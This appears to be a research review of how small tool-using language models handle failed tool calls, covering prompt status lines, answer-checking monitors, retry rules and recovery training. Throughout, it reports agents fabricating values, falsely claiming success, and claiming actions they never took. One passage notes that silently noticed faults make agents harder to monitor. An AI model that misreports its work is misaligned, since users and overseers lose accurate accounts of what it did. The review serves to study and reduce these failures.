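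| Result under the standard prompt | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks, no fault | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| Recovered from signalled, persistent failures | 22.9% | 28.4% |
| Completed tasks, unsignalled transient failure | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Completed tasks, unsignalled persistent failure | 4.5% | 2.3% |

The larger model was hardly better at the tasks when the tools worked. It recovered more often from persistent errors that the tool reported, but had no advantage when the tool failed without signaling it. Total size is a rough measure here because the 35B model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, whereas Qwen3.6-27B, another of the six models, uses all of its parameters.

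### Do larger models copy failed calls less?

Gumaan's experiments provide the most direct evidence of how size matters among very small models. Within the SmolLM2 family, recording a failed call made that call's tokens more likely at every size, but the effect was weaker in larger models.

| Model | Rise per token (nats) | Each token becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 1.21 | 3.4 times as likely |
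| SmolLM2-360M | 0.93 | 2.5 times as likely |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.71 | 2.0 times as likely |

The larger models did better only because copying weakened, by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. The error message had about the same effect in all three models, so the larger ones didn't make better use of it. In program repair, copying was also weaker in the 360M model than in the 135M model.

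The pattern doesn't hold across model families. Qwen3-0.6B had a larger rise per token (1.47 nats) than SmolLM2-135M, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. Differences in training can therefore hide the effect of size.

Gumaan also fitted a line through all six models. If N is the number of parameters, the line gives the corrective gain, in nats per call, as approximately:

G(N) = 9.51 × log₁₀(N / 37.6 billion)

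The gain is negative when a record of a failed call makes a repeat more likely. Gumaan argues against using the fitted line to estimate the size above which models might learn from their failed calls. The line reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, 22 times the size of his largest model, which has 1.7 billion. When he left out one model at a time, the crossing point ranged from 20 to 79 billion.

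The trend may also not be linear. In larger models, copying could keep weakening or the error message could start to have more influence, and results from models below 2 billion parameters can't show which happens. If the gain fell to zero, repeats could still occur, but recording the failure would no longer make them more likely.

### Why do reasoning models notice fewer failures?

A reasoning model deliberates at length in writing before it answers. Kraishan compared three such models with ordinary models from the same families, matching them by task, fault and run to give 450 pairs. Each reasoning model could use up to 2,048 tokens to deliberate. In the table, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second is for the reasoning model.

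| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.2% → 82.0% | 70.8% → 75.2% | 68.3% → 66.5% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 82.5% → 78.6% | 65.9% → 74.6% | 42.1% → 38.9% |
| Qwen3 | 84.0% → 67.5% | 74.8% → 92.6% | 46.6% → 44.2% |
| All pairs, difference | −9.3 points | +10.4 points | −2.4 points |

The reasoning models noticed fewer faults and changed their next action more often, but they didn't recover more often. The confidence interval for recovery runs from 9.3 points worse to 4.5 points better, so a small benefit is still possible. Changing the next action doesn't always help, for example after a timeout.

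Much of the difference comes from Qwen3, the only family with a reliable increase in changed actions. Claude's lower rate of noticing faults wasn't statistically significant in a second analysis, and DeepSeek's wasn't significant in either analysis. DeepSeek-R1's lost calls may also have distorted its comparison. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models.

Kraishan suggests that deliberation may help a model more with thinking of another action than with checking a value. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) cites work that found reasoning-enhanced models hallucinate tools more often.

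RetryRealistic seems to suggest the opposite. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrications by 8.3 percentage points overall, and fabrications rose in all four models. The share of correct answers barely changed, so honest failures must have fallen from 37.1% to about 29%. Written reasoning therefore seems to have helped mainly by leading agents to admit failure instead of giving false answers.

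Both findings can be true, because the experiments made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning. Kraishan compared models with different training and prompted all of them to work step by step. Models may do much better with some reasoning than with none, but gain little from reasoning for longer.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan's recovery rate doesn't depend on the final answer, so it would stay the same even if deliberation made the answers more honest, as written reasoning did in RetryRealistic.

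Reasoning models may also notice some faults without mentioning them. Kraishan's study would count an agent that silently switched tools as changing its action, but not as noticing the fault. Silent noticing would fit the Qwen3 results, where noticing fell by 16.6 points and changed actions rose by 17.8. But the study can't show whether an agent silently noticed a fault or changed its plan for some other reason.

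An agent that recognises a problem without saying so is also harder to monitor by reading what it writes. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a hosted model released in September 2026, that problematic behaviour is harder for an observer to detect in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in its external deployment.

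## Which changes to prompts, transcripts and runtime checks help?

A developer can change how a small model responds to a failed tool by editing the prompt, the transcript or the harness, without retraining the model. Each change addresses a particular kind of failure. For example, running the tools before enforcing an answer format restores calls that a schema had blocked, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing a bank balance.

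### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues audited nine agent frameworks and found that none came with prompt instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails, though developers may add their own.

One remedy is a short addition to the prompt. Before answering, the model must write one line, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. It must choose FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, and the prompt lists examples such as errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. The answer goes on the next line.

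Under the deployment prompt, adding the instruction cut dishonest responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 97 to 6 out of 688. Responses improved on 92 questions and got worse on one. The researchers also added the instruction to the unchanged prompts of three frameworks.

| Prompt | Dishonest without the status line | Dishonest with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment prompt | 14.10% | 0.87% |
| CrewAI (8 of the 16 fictional systems) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
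| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

The instruction helped in every framework, but less than it did with the researchers' own prompt. With smolagents, it removed only about half of the dishonest responses.

Two other instructions told the model to verify the tool's result without giving it a failure state to declare. Adding one to the deployment prompt lowered the dishonest rate to 6.54%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool's value with the other lowered it to 4.51%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. The list of examples may also have contributed, because it names redacted and unreadable values, which had caused most of the dishonest responses.

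The status line adds a few tokens to each response and gives other software a simple signal. Between 99.69% and 99.89% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports. Almost half of the responses without the line were fabrications, so a program should treat a missing line as a warning. The line doesn't guarantee that the rest of the response is true, because some responses correctly marked FAILED also contained an invented reason.

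The experiment doesn't show what the instruction does when the tool works. Every payload was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED and declined to answer would have scored perfectly. Suppose a tool fails on 20 of 1,000 lookups. At the rates above, the status line would prevent between two and three dishonest responses. If it also made the model reject just 1% of the 980 good results, the user would lose about ten correct answers. A developer should therefore run the same questions with a working tool and count the false FAILED lines before relying on the instruction.

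Sethi and colleagues tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small models follow instructions less reliably, so they may omit the line more often or write OK by default.

### Instructions to be honest or to check results

More general instructions have had mixed results. Kaynar and colleagues added a clause to their agents' prompts telling them to say when data was unavailable and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. Across their four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs. The share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% to 44.9%), so the clause mainly replaced false answers with admissions of failure.

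The rule about missing data worked best when the tool reported an error. Fabrications fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied and from 13% to 7% when a login was missing. With partial data, they went from 38% to 40%. The rule is of little use if the agent doesn't detect that rows are missing.

Kraishan tried to help the agent notice problems by adding a line to the prompt asking it to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it had expected. With this line, the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed problems 0.6 percentage points more often, and the reasoning version 2.5 points more often. Neither change was statistically significant. For corrupted values, where a check should matter most, the detection rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Recovery, repeated calls and false alarms didn't change measurably either. Kraishan tested only one prompt on two versions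 of one hosted model, so other wordings or models could behave differently.

Kraishan contrasts this with *Tools Fail*, where a warning about the calculator helped four of five models. He suggests that checking is harder during a task, when the agent also has a plan to carry out. It may also matter whether the model has enough information to spot the error. A model can redo a sum, and it can see that `[REDACTED]` isn't a balance, which may be why the verification instructions in Sethi and colleagues' test helped. But if a share price is corrupted, an instruction to check it doesn't give the model another figure to compare it with.

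### Checking the final answer against the tool outputs

Software can do some of this checking without relying on the agent. In RetryRealistic, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compares the agent's final answer with everything the tools returned. It works in this order:

1. Code extracts the main values from the answer. If there are none, as in "I saved the result to a file", it asks the agent to state its result and checks the new answer.
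2. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned. It rejects the answer if the two don't match.
3. For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them appears there. Recalculation comes first because a correct total may not appear in any single output.
4. If the answer passes, a second language model checks for goal drift, which means answering a different question from the one the user asked. An answer about Reykjavik's population instead of Iceland's would be an example.

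A rejection comes with advice, and the agent may revise its answer once. A mistaken rejection therefore doesn't have to cost a correct answer.

Code does most of these checks because a language model did them badly. In an early version, the second model judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The monitor also supervises the agent during the task. Once an error appears, the second model reviews the transcript after every step, along with counts of identical retries and consecutive errors. It can send the agent advice up to five times per run, such as to stop repeating a call or to look for another source.

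| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Code-only version | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

The full monitor raised the small Llama-3.1-8B model's share of correct answers from 19% to 39%. Llama-3.1-70B's share rose from 33% to 55%, and DeepSeek-V4's from 68% to 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recalculation step caused some unnecessary rejections because it misread tasks that required converting a total further.

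The second model behind these gains was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model stronger than any of the agents. That is a serious drawback for anyone who chose a small model to save money or keep data on their own machine. The monitor called Sonnet 6.4 times per run on average, while the agent took about 11 steps. Part of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement may reflect Sonnet's ability to suggest another route. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test step-by-step supervision without the final check, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

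The code-only version may still use a model, despite its name. The researchers describe it as the final check without the drift test, but don't say whether Sonnet still supervised the individual steps. If Sonnet did, this version saves at most one model call per run. It also didn't raise DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers, which was 66.3%, compared with 67.6% without a monitor.

Both versions are largely ineffective against partial data. The full monitor lowered fabrications after this fault from 38.3% to 32.1%, while the rate with the code-only version was 40.7%. Supervision starts only after a visible error, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The final check doesn't help much either. If a tool returns half the rows of a sales table, the code recalculates the total from the same half and gets the same wrong answer. To catch this, the check would need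 information from outside the payload, such as the number of rows in the full table.

### Four treatments for repeated calls

Gumaan tested four ways to stop a model from repeating a failed call. His earlier measurements suggested that small models repeat these calls mainly because they copy them from the transcript, so he expected treatments that act on the call's text to work best.

The first treatment replaces the failed call and its error with a short description. For a search with a wrong argument name, the replacement might be only `[attempt 1 failed: search, unknown argument name]`. The harness writes the description from its own error data, without another model call.

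The second bans the exact failed call at the decoder, the software that picks each token, and leaves the transcript unchanged. The decoder blocks only the call's last token, and only when the model has already written the rest of the call. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which often starts with the same words.

The third adds an instruction not to repeat a failed call. The fourth deletes the failed attempt so that the model continues as if it had never happened.

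Qwen2.5-0.5B then attempted 24 ToolShed tasks under each treatment, with up to six steps per task. In the table, "exact repeats" is the share of failed actions that copied an earlier failed action in the same run. A run counts as a loop if the model repeated an action and used all its steps.

| Treatment | Tasks solved | Exact repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
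| Instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Short description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deletion | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Decoder ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Short description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

The ban reduced repeats more than any other single treatment. The short description reduced them less, and with so few tasks that drop could be due to chance. Gumaan's probability measurements on all six of his models are better evidence for the description. The description lowered the log-probability of the failed call by about 13 nats on average, and the models almost never reproduced that call. In a further test, a bare `[attempt 1 failed]` worked at least as well as a description with a diagnosis, so most of the benefit comes from removing the call's text.

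Deletion made repeats much more common because it restores the input that led to the mistake. The model in this test always picked the most likely token, so the same input produced the same call. A model that chooses its tokens partly at random would sometimes write something else. If it makes the wrong call 70% of the time from a given transcript, it has about a one-in-three chance (0.7³) of making the same mistake on all of the next three attempts. Deletion would probably do less harm to such a model, but it would still remove the only evidence that the call was wrong.

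The model still solved 10 of 24 tasks with the ban, and it solved 8 with the description, a drop that could be chance. Gumaan points out that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the task needed a tool call. In one case, the model said it had cancelled a meeting but had not called the tool to do so. Stopping a loop leaves such a model more steps, but it may not use them well.

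A ban can also lead the model to replace an exact repeat with a nearly identical call. In the task where Qwen2.5-0.5B had tried to save a conversion with the invalid argument `str(54.6806)`, the ban stopped it from sending the same call again, but it kept the invalid argument and added pieces of the error message as a new one. All four remaining attempts failed. Gumaan found no more repeats when counting them after sorting the arguments and ignoring differences in spacing. But that count also leaves out calls with an extra argument, so 8% may understate how often the model was still stuck.

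The instruction not to repeat had the opposite pattern. It raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but its effect on repeats was small enough to be due to chance. In the probability measurements, it didn't make the failed call less likely. It also cut the average run from 67 generated tokens to 47. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why it helped, and an improvement of four tasks for one very small model only justifies further testing.

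Among the other treatments, the description makes the transcript slightly shorter, but it can leave out something the model needs, such as the exact value that was wrong. The ban adds no tokens, but it requires control over the decoder, which a developer is more likely to have with a local model than a hosted one. It is also the wrong response to a timeout, because the same call may work a moment later.

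### Why code should retry temporary errors

A call that times out is usually fine, so the right response is to wait and send it again. Retrying takes no language skill, and several models in ScrambleToolBench seldom did it immediately. If the harness handles the retry, only the eventual result enters the transcript. This keeps out the failed attempt, which a small model might copy later, and the retry doesn't use up one of the model's steps.

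The EffGen framework by Srivastava and colleagues uses a common rule called exponential backoff. After k failed attempts, the software waits:

delay = b × 2^k × (1 + j)

Here b is a base delay and j is a random addition called jitter. By default, b is one second and the jitter setting is 0.5. If j varies between 0 and 0.5, the wait is two to three seconds after the first failure and four to six after the second. No wait may exceed 30 seconds. The growing delay gives a failing service time to recover, and the jitter keeps many programs from retrying at once.

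The default limit of three, in the rule as the paper prints it, allows a first call and two retries. If each retry has a 50% chance of success, as in RetryRealistic, two retries resolve 75% of temporary failures. If both retries fail, the harness should pass the error to the model, which can then try another source or tell the user.

The rule applies only to errors that may be temporary. EffGen stops immediately if an access key is missing or a setting is invalid. *ChromaFlow* (2026) gives missing files and commands that keep failing as examples where retrying takes time but gives the model no new evidence. An empty list with status "ok" doesn't trigger the rule, because the tool hasn't reported an error.

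In their own runs, Srivastava and colleagues report automatic recovery from 97.9% of 2,134 network timeouts and 91.6% of 4,247 tool failures. They give no comparison with a model doing the retrying, so these figures don't show that code retries better than a model. The figures also measure how many errors were recovered rather than how many answers were correct.

Many developers set up retries badly. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) examined 113 retry configurations from 23 software projects. 31% of the configurations retried with no delay, and only one used jitter. None of the projects coordinated retries between services, so attempts can multiply. If a harness tries a search three times, and the search client tries each request three times, a single tool call can send nine requests to a service that is already overloaded.

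An automatic retry is riskier for a tool that places orders, because it could create a duplicate. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts such a retry only if there is proof that the first attempt had no effect and can no longer take effect, or if the service guarantees that repeating it with the same identifier won't create a duplicate. Models can choose the wrong identifier. In one test, the prompt gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted model, a valid identifier and an invalid one. The model reused the valid one in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The harness can prevent this error by storing the original identifier and attaching it to every retry.

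### The Iceland search with these remedies

Suppose the search for "population of Iceland" first returns "504 Gateway Timeout". The harness waits two or three seconds and retries without passing the error to the model. The second attempt returns an empty list with status "ok", and the harness passes this result to the model.

The model changes the query but writes `search(q="Iceland number of inhabitants")`, with the wrong argument name. The harness replaces this call with a short description of the error, and the decoder blocks the exact string. The model then uses the right name, `query`, and gets another empty list.

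The model must now begin its answer with `retrieval_status: FAILED`. It could then add that the search found nothing and that, from memory, Iceland has about 390,000 people, so 2% is roughly 7,800. This answer is useful if the instructions allow estimates, but RetryRealistic's final check would reject it because neither 390,000 nor 7,800 appears in a tool output. A developer who wants such estimates must exempt values that the model labels as remembered.

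The same check would catch an invented population of 512,340 if the model did the multiplication itself. It could miss the invented number if the calculator did the multiplication, because the result would then be a tool output and the check needs to find only one of the answer's main values. A stricter version would also trace the numbers that go into the calculator. It would trace 0.02 to the user's question but find no source for 512,340 in the question or the search results. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test this kind of check.

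## Can small models be trained to recover from tool failures?

Training can change what a small model tends to do after a failed tool call, but only if the training examples or rewards cover failed calls. Many common training methods don't cover them, or cover them in a way that encourages guessing.

### What successful examples leave out

Developers often train small agents by distillation. A larger "teacher" model solves tasks with tools, and the small "student" learns to reproduce the teacher's transcripts. Gao and colleagues write the training loss for one transcript as:

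L = −Σ log P(r(i), a(i) | q, h(i−1))

Here q is the question, h(i−1) is everything that has happened so far, and r(i) and a(i) are the teacher's next reasoning and action. The loss falls as the student assigns a higher probability to r(i) and a(i). If every tool call in the training transcripts worked, no history h contains an error message or an empty result, so the student is never trained on what to write after one.

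Distillation teaches small models the basics of tool use. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) found that most of the models it tested, except the 7-billion-parameter ones, couldn't act as agents from a prompt alone and often wrote incorrect or unparseable actions. Distillation improved models of every size tested, but the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar tools. Gao and colleagues found that distillation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of movie-database tasks from 69% to 65%, and Qwen3-8B's from 79% to 70%.

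Developers usually select training transcripts for their correct final answers, so a selected transcript may include a failed search that the teacher model got around. A teacher with 32 billion parameters can fill the gap with memorized knowledge that a small student lacks, and a student that copies this step can learn to answer without knowing the facts. Liu and colleagues found that a large model's transcripts often rely on such knowledge.

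### How a reward for correct answers favours guessing

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. When a tool has failed, an honest report of the failure gets 0. A guess that is right with probability p has an average reward of p, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

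Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the search has failed, and the model reports this honestly in three attempts and guesses correctly in a fourth. The correct guess scores 1 and the honest reports score 0, so the average reward is 0.25. The guess is 0.75 above average and each report is 0.25 below it, so training makes the guess more likely and the reports less likely. If the guess had been wrong, all four attempts would have scored 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the comparison.

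Gao and colleagues add a second reward of 1 for following the required format, but a well-formatted guess also earns this reward. They use a language model to judge correctness from the whole attempt, so it could reject an unsupported guess that an exact-match rule would accept.

Benchmarks can have the same bias. In the trace where Qwen2.5-7B made three format errors and told the user that it couldn't find the names, the benchmark counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer, so admitting this scored the same as inventing a number.

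### PALADIN: training on failed calls

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 transcripts, about 80% of which contained a failure. They started with tasks from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and simulated timeouts, server errors, rejected logins and malformed outputs at chosen points. They cut each failed transcript off at its first failure, and GPT-5 wrote a continuation in which the agent retried, changed the call, switched tools or stopped with an explanation. They included the other 20%, which had no failures, so that the models wouldn't forget how to use working tools.

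The training loss gives the recovery steps extra attention:

L = L(SFT) + λL(rec)

L(SFT) is the usual loss for imitating successful transcripts. L(rec) covers only the text after a "Recovery:" tag, and λ sets its weight.

When a tool call fails at run time, PALADIN also finds the most similar of more than 55 stored example failures and gives the model the matching recovery action. The examples are organised around the error types in *ToolScan* (2024), which mainly describe mistakes in a model's own calls, such as an invented argument name. Vuddanti and colleagues added failures of the tools themselves.

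The next table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered in the paper's own test, PaladinEval.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful transcripts | PALADIN without the lookup | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B (larger) | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (larger) | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
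| AM-Thinking V1 (larger) | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

The paper's main result is a rise from 23.75% to 89.86% for Gemma-3-12B, which is slightly too large to count as small in this report. The results table lists the second figure as 89.68%, so two digits may have been swapped. Without the lookup, the model reached only 61.4%.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model tested, training on recoveries did no better than training on successful transcripts unless the lookup was also available. A baseline that had access to ready-made recovery actions 70% of the time, and used a 12-billion-parameter model to detect errors, raised Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate to 63.4%. The paper doesn't describe any recovery training for this baseline. Advice at the moment of failure may therefore help a small model more than recovery training does, but the researchers didn't test an untrained model with the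 full lookup, so how much the training adds is unknown.

Written recoveries still seem to matter. Models trained on failures without written recoveries tended to retry once and rarely changed their plan or switched tools. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

The evidence that PALADIN works on unfamiliar tools and failures is weak. According to the abstract, it retains 95.2% of its recovery performance on unseen tools, but the paper has no table of those results. The reported recovery rates for unseen failures match those in the main test for all four models, so they don't look like a separate measurement. Llama-3.1-8B's recovery rate also rose from 18.3% to 73.3% on prompts from another benchmark, which is better evidence, although those prompts ran in the same simulator.

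In the study, GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools, and graded the results using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. A model could therefore score well partly because its recoveries matched the strategies in GPT-5's grading guidelines.

The grades don't show how often the models reported failure honestly. Vuddanti and colleagues count "hallucinated successes", where an agent falsely claims success. For Llama-3.1-8B, these fell from 82.4% of failures to 19.3%. But for the trained Gemma-3-12B, they made up 17.5% of failures, while only 10.3% of failures were not recovered. Either some cases were graded as both recovered and hallucinated successes, or the grading is inconsistent, so the cases left after subtracting both categories can't be counted as honest reports.

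Some of the recovery advice wouldn't help an agent that has only a search tool and a calculator. For example, the advice for a rejected login includes refreshing access tokens and synchronising the system clock.

### Training a model to search every time

Liu and colleagues trained small models not to answer from memory. In their Always-Search Policy, they told the teacher, Qwen3-32B, to act as if it knew nothing about the world and to look up every fact. They then discarded transcripts in which it answered from memory, for example with the words "I remember", and those whose final answer had an F1 score of 0.65 or less.

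In a second version, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own transcripts and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Searches per question (HotpotQA) | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.72 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| Standard distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Always-search, teacher's transcripts | 2.47 | 57.6 | 70.6 |
| Always-search, on-policy | 2.84 | 56.2 | 61.4 |

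The abstract reports gains over standard distillation of 17.3 points on Bamboogle and 15.3 on HotpotQA. The table supports the Bamboogle figure, apart from rounding. But on HotpotQA, the table shows a gain of 9.7 points over standard distillation, and 15.3 is the gain over the untrained model.

Training helped Qwen3-0.6B even more on HotpotQA, raising its score from 19.4 to 47.0. But on MuSiQue, Llama-3.2-3B scored lower after always-search training (14.4) than after standard distillation (20.6).

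The extra searches also take time. Training on the teacher's transcripts raised Qwen3-1.7B's time per question from 1.8 seconds to about 3.1, still well below Qwen3-32B's 10.3 or so. The trained models lost accuracy when they answered even a few queries from memory, so skipping some searches to save time isn't a good option.

The researchers replaced 10% of the search results with failed ones. They report that the untrained and conventionally distilled models dropped by 12.1 points, while the two always-search versions dropped by only 2.3 and 1.7 points, even though they depend heavily on search.

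In one kind of failure, the search returned unrelated documents, and the model that summarises results returned a message that it had found no useful information. The always-search models then planned a new search, while the untrained model made up an answer. This is direct evidence that training can improve how a small model responds when a search finds nothing useful, although the paper doesn't report how often each response occurred. The message was also a clearer sign of failure than an empty list would have been.

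In the other kind, the documents were similar to the right ones but misleading. The always-search models lost 4.8 points, compared with 15.3 for the untrained model and 18.7 for the distilled one. Liu and colleagues think the trained models learned to check information, which is surprising because their training prompt included an instruction to trust search results.

Only 10% of results failed, so a second query would usually have worked. The test doesn't show what happens when every search comes back empty. The student learns to search again, but its training examples probably never show when to stop and report failure, because an answer such as "I couldn't find it" shares almost no words with the reference answer and would fail the F1 filter.

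### Training the choice between memory and search

AdaSearch uses two stages of training to teach a model to make the decision that Liu and colleagues take away from it. The main experiments used the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

In the first stage, the model practises answering questions both from memory and with a search engine. In the second, it learns to predict whether its memory is good enough. For each training question, the researchers sample K answers from memory and calculate the share that are correct:

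p = correct answers / K

The right decision is to answer from memory if p reaches a chosen threshold, and to search otherwise. The model has to explain its reasoning before it decides.

Lin and colleagues want to avoid constant searches because many of them are unnecessary. Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with a search engine, searched for every question in their test, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. AdaSearch made far fewer unnecessary searches but was slightly less accurate than always searching.

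This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that small models should always search. Liu and colleagues tested models that had been trained not to rely on memory, and let them skip individual searches within multi-step questions, where one wrong fact can make the later steps wrong. AdaSearch models practise recalling facts and decide once per question whether to search. But AdaSearch was no more accurate than always searching. Its main benefit is fewer searches, which also means fewer chances for a search to fail.

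### Removing the memory

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) try to keep a model from learning facts. Before training, they replace the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as `PERSON184`. The model can still learn grammar and reasoning, but it has few chances to connect a fact with a name. The same software also replaces names in the user's question and restores them in the answer.

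Researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on text with placeholders to suppress its knowledge. Without any supporting text, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text answered 40.3% of questions correctly on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, while its counterpart answered 3.8% correctly.

The researchers then gave two 1.7-billion-parameter models a Wikipedia search tool. The models could decide whether to search, and had to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. An answer is unsupported if the retrieved text doesn't back it up.

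| Questions | Used search, ordinary → suppressed | Unsupported answers, ordinary → suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41% → 56% | 21.5% → 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 38% → 49% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| FEVER | 34% → 47% | 14.9% → 8.6% |

The suppressed model searched more and gave fewer unsupported answers, but it still gave some. A model can produce a plausible value without remembering a fact, especially since the researchers left numbers and dates in the training text. These models also had much less training than most small models in use. The 1.7-billion-parameter pair was trained on 10 billion tokens. The researchers also fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark.

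### What each model might do with an empty search

None of these studies tested a search for Iceland's population that returns an empty list every time. The table separates experimental results from what the training methods suggest.

| Training | Observed | Inference for the Iceland search |
|---|---|---|
| PALADIN | Recovers from many simulated failures when it has the lookup | Would try another query or tool if the software recognised the empty list as a failure, and might then stop and explain |
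| Always-search | Plans a new search after a message that nothing useful was found | Would change the query, but might keep searching to its limit or guess if every search failed |
| AdaSearch | Decides whether to search before it sees any result | Might answer from memory without searching. If it did search, it would probably guess after repeated empty results |
| Knowledge-suppressed | Gives fewer unsupported answers and abstains more often when evidence is poor | Would be more likely to abstain, but could still invent a number |

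AdaSearch is particularly vulnerable to failed searches because it searches only when it has rated its memory inadequate, which leaves it without its best fallback. Its reward also gives no credit for disclosing that it has neither a search result nor adequate memory. A knowledge-suppressed model has no useful fallback either, so it couldn't give the labelled estimate of 390,000 that might satisfy a casual user.

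### Learning a tool by trying it out

Models need a different kind of practice to recover from failures caused by their own faulty calls. Gao and colleagues' method, ToolMaster, teaches a model to test unfamiliar tools before relying on them. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote transcripts in which it made a plan, tried out the tools and corrected its own mistakes. The student models first imitated transcripts from a set of 1,500 questions, then practised on 800 more with reinforcement learning.

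On the question about first names that the ToolRL model had failed, ToolMaster first tested the name-extraction tool on two names. It then found the sibling and reached the right answer in six calls, with no format errors.

| Model and test | Untrained | Standard distillation | ToolMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, StableToolBench | 43.4% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolHop | 16.7% | 27.4% | 37.4% |
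| Qwen3-8B, StableToolBench | 47.6% | 59.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolHop | 38.6% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

StableToolBench resembles the training tasks, while ToolHop uses different tools and requires several steps. Gao and colleagues had a language model sort Qwen2.5-7B's ToolHop errors before and after training into missing tool calls, failed executions and faulty reasoning. Failed executions, which include wrong arguments, fell the most, but the paper's text doesn't give the counts, so the size of the drop is unclear.

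Tool trials and self-correction both helped in further tests. After the imitation stage alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.7% on StableToolBench. It scored 55.4% when the training transcripts left out tool trials and 56.2% when they left out self-correction. On the hardest tasks, leaving out self-correction lowered the score slightly more than leaving out the trials.

The trained model made 5.8 tool calls per task on StableToolBench, compared with 2.7 for the untrained one. The extra calls are reasonable for a search or a calculation, but a trial call to a tool that changes data or places an order could do real harm. Gao and colleagues recommend safeguards or an isolated test environment for such tools.

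The researchers didn't make working tools fail on purpose, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle timeouts or empty searches. Trying the tool first could still help in those cases, because if a test query succeeds, a later empty result is less likely to be due to a broken search tool.

### Rewarding an honest report

Cohen and colleagues come closest to training a model to state that it has no answer. They split the training data into two parts, fine-tuned each model on the first and tested it on the second. Wherever a model answered wrongly, they replaced the target answer with "I don't know the answer" and trained the model again.

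They compared this with models that abstained whenever their confidence was below a threshold. For the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, 55.1% of attempted answers were correct after the extra training, compared with 45.6% with the threshold. Recall, the share of all questions the model answered correctly, dropped slightly, from 31.9% to 29.9%. This method teaches a model to recognise questions it tends to get wrong, which isn't the same as recognising that a tool has failed.

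Reinforcement learning could reward honest reports directly. As in the earlier calculation of when to answer, let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one cost c. If an honest report after a tool failure earns v, guessing pays only if:

p > (v + c) / (1 + c)

With c = 0.5 and v = 0.2, the model should guess only if it is at least 47% sure. Both values are zero in AdaSearch's reward, so there the model should guess if it has any chance of being right.

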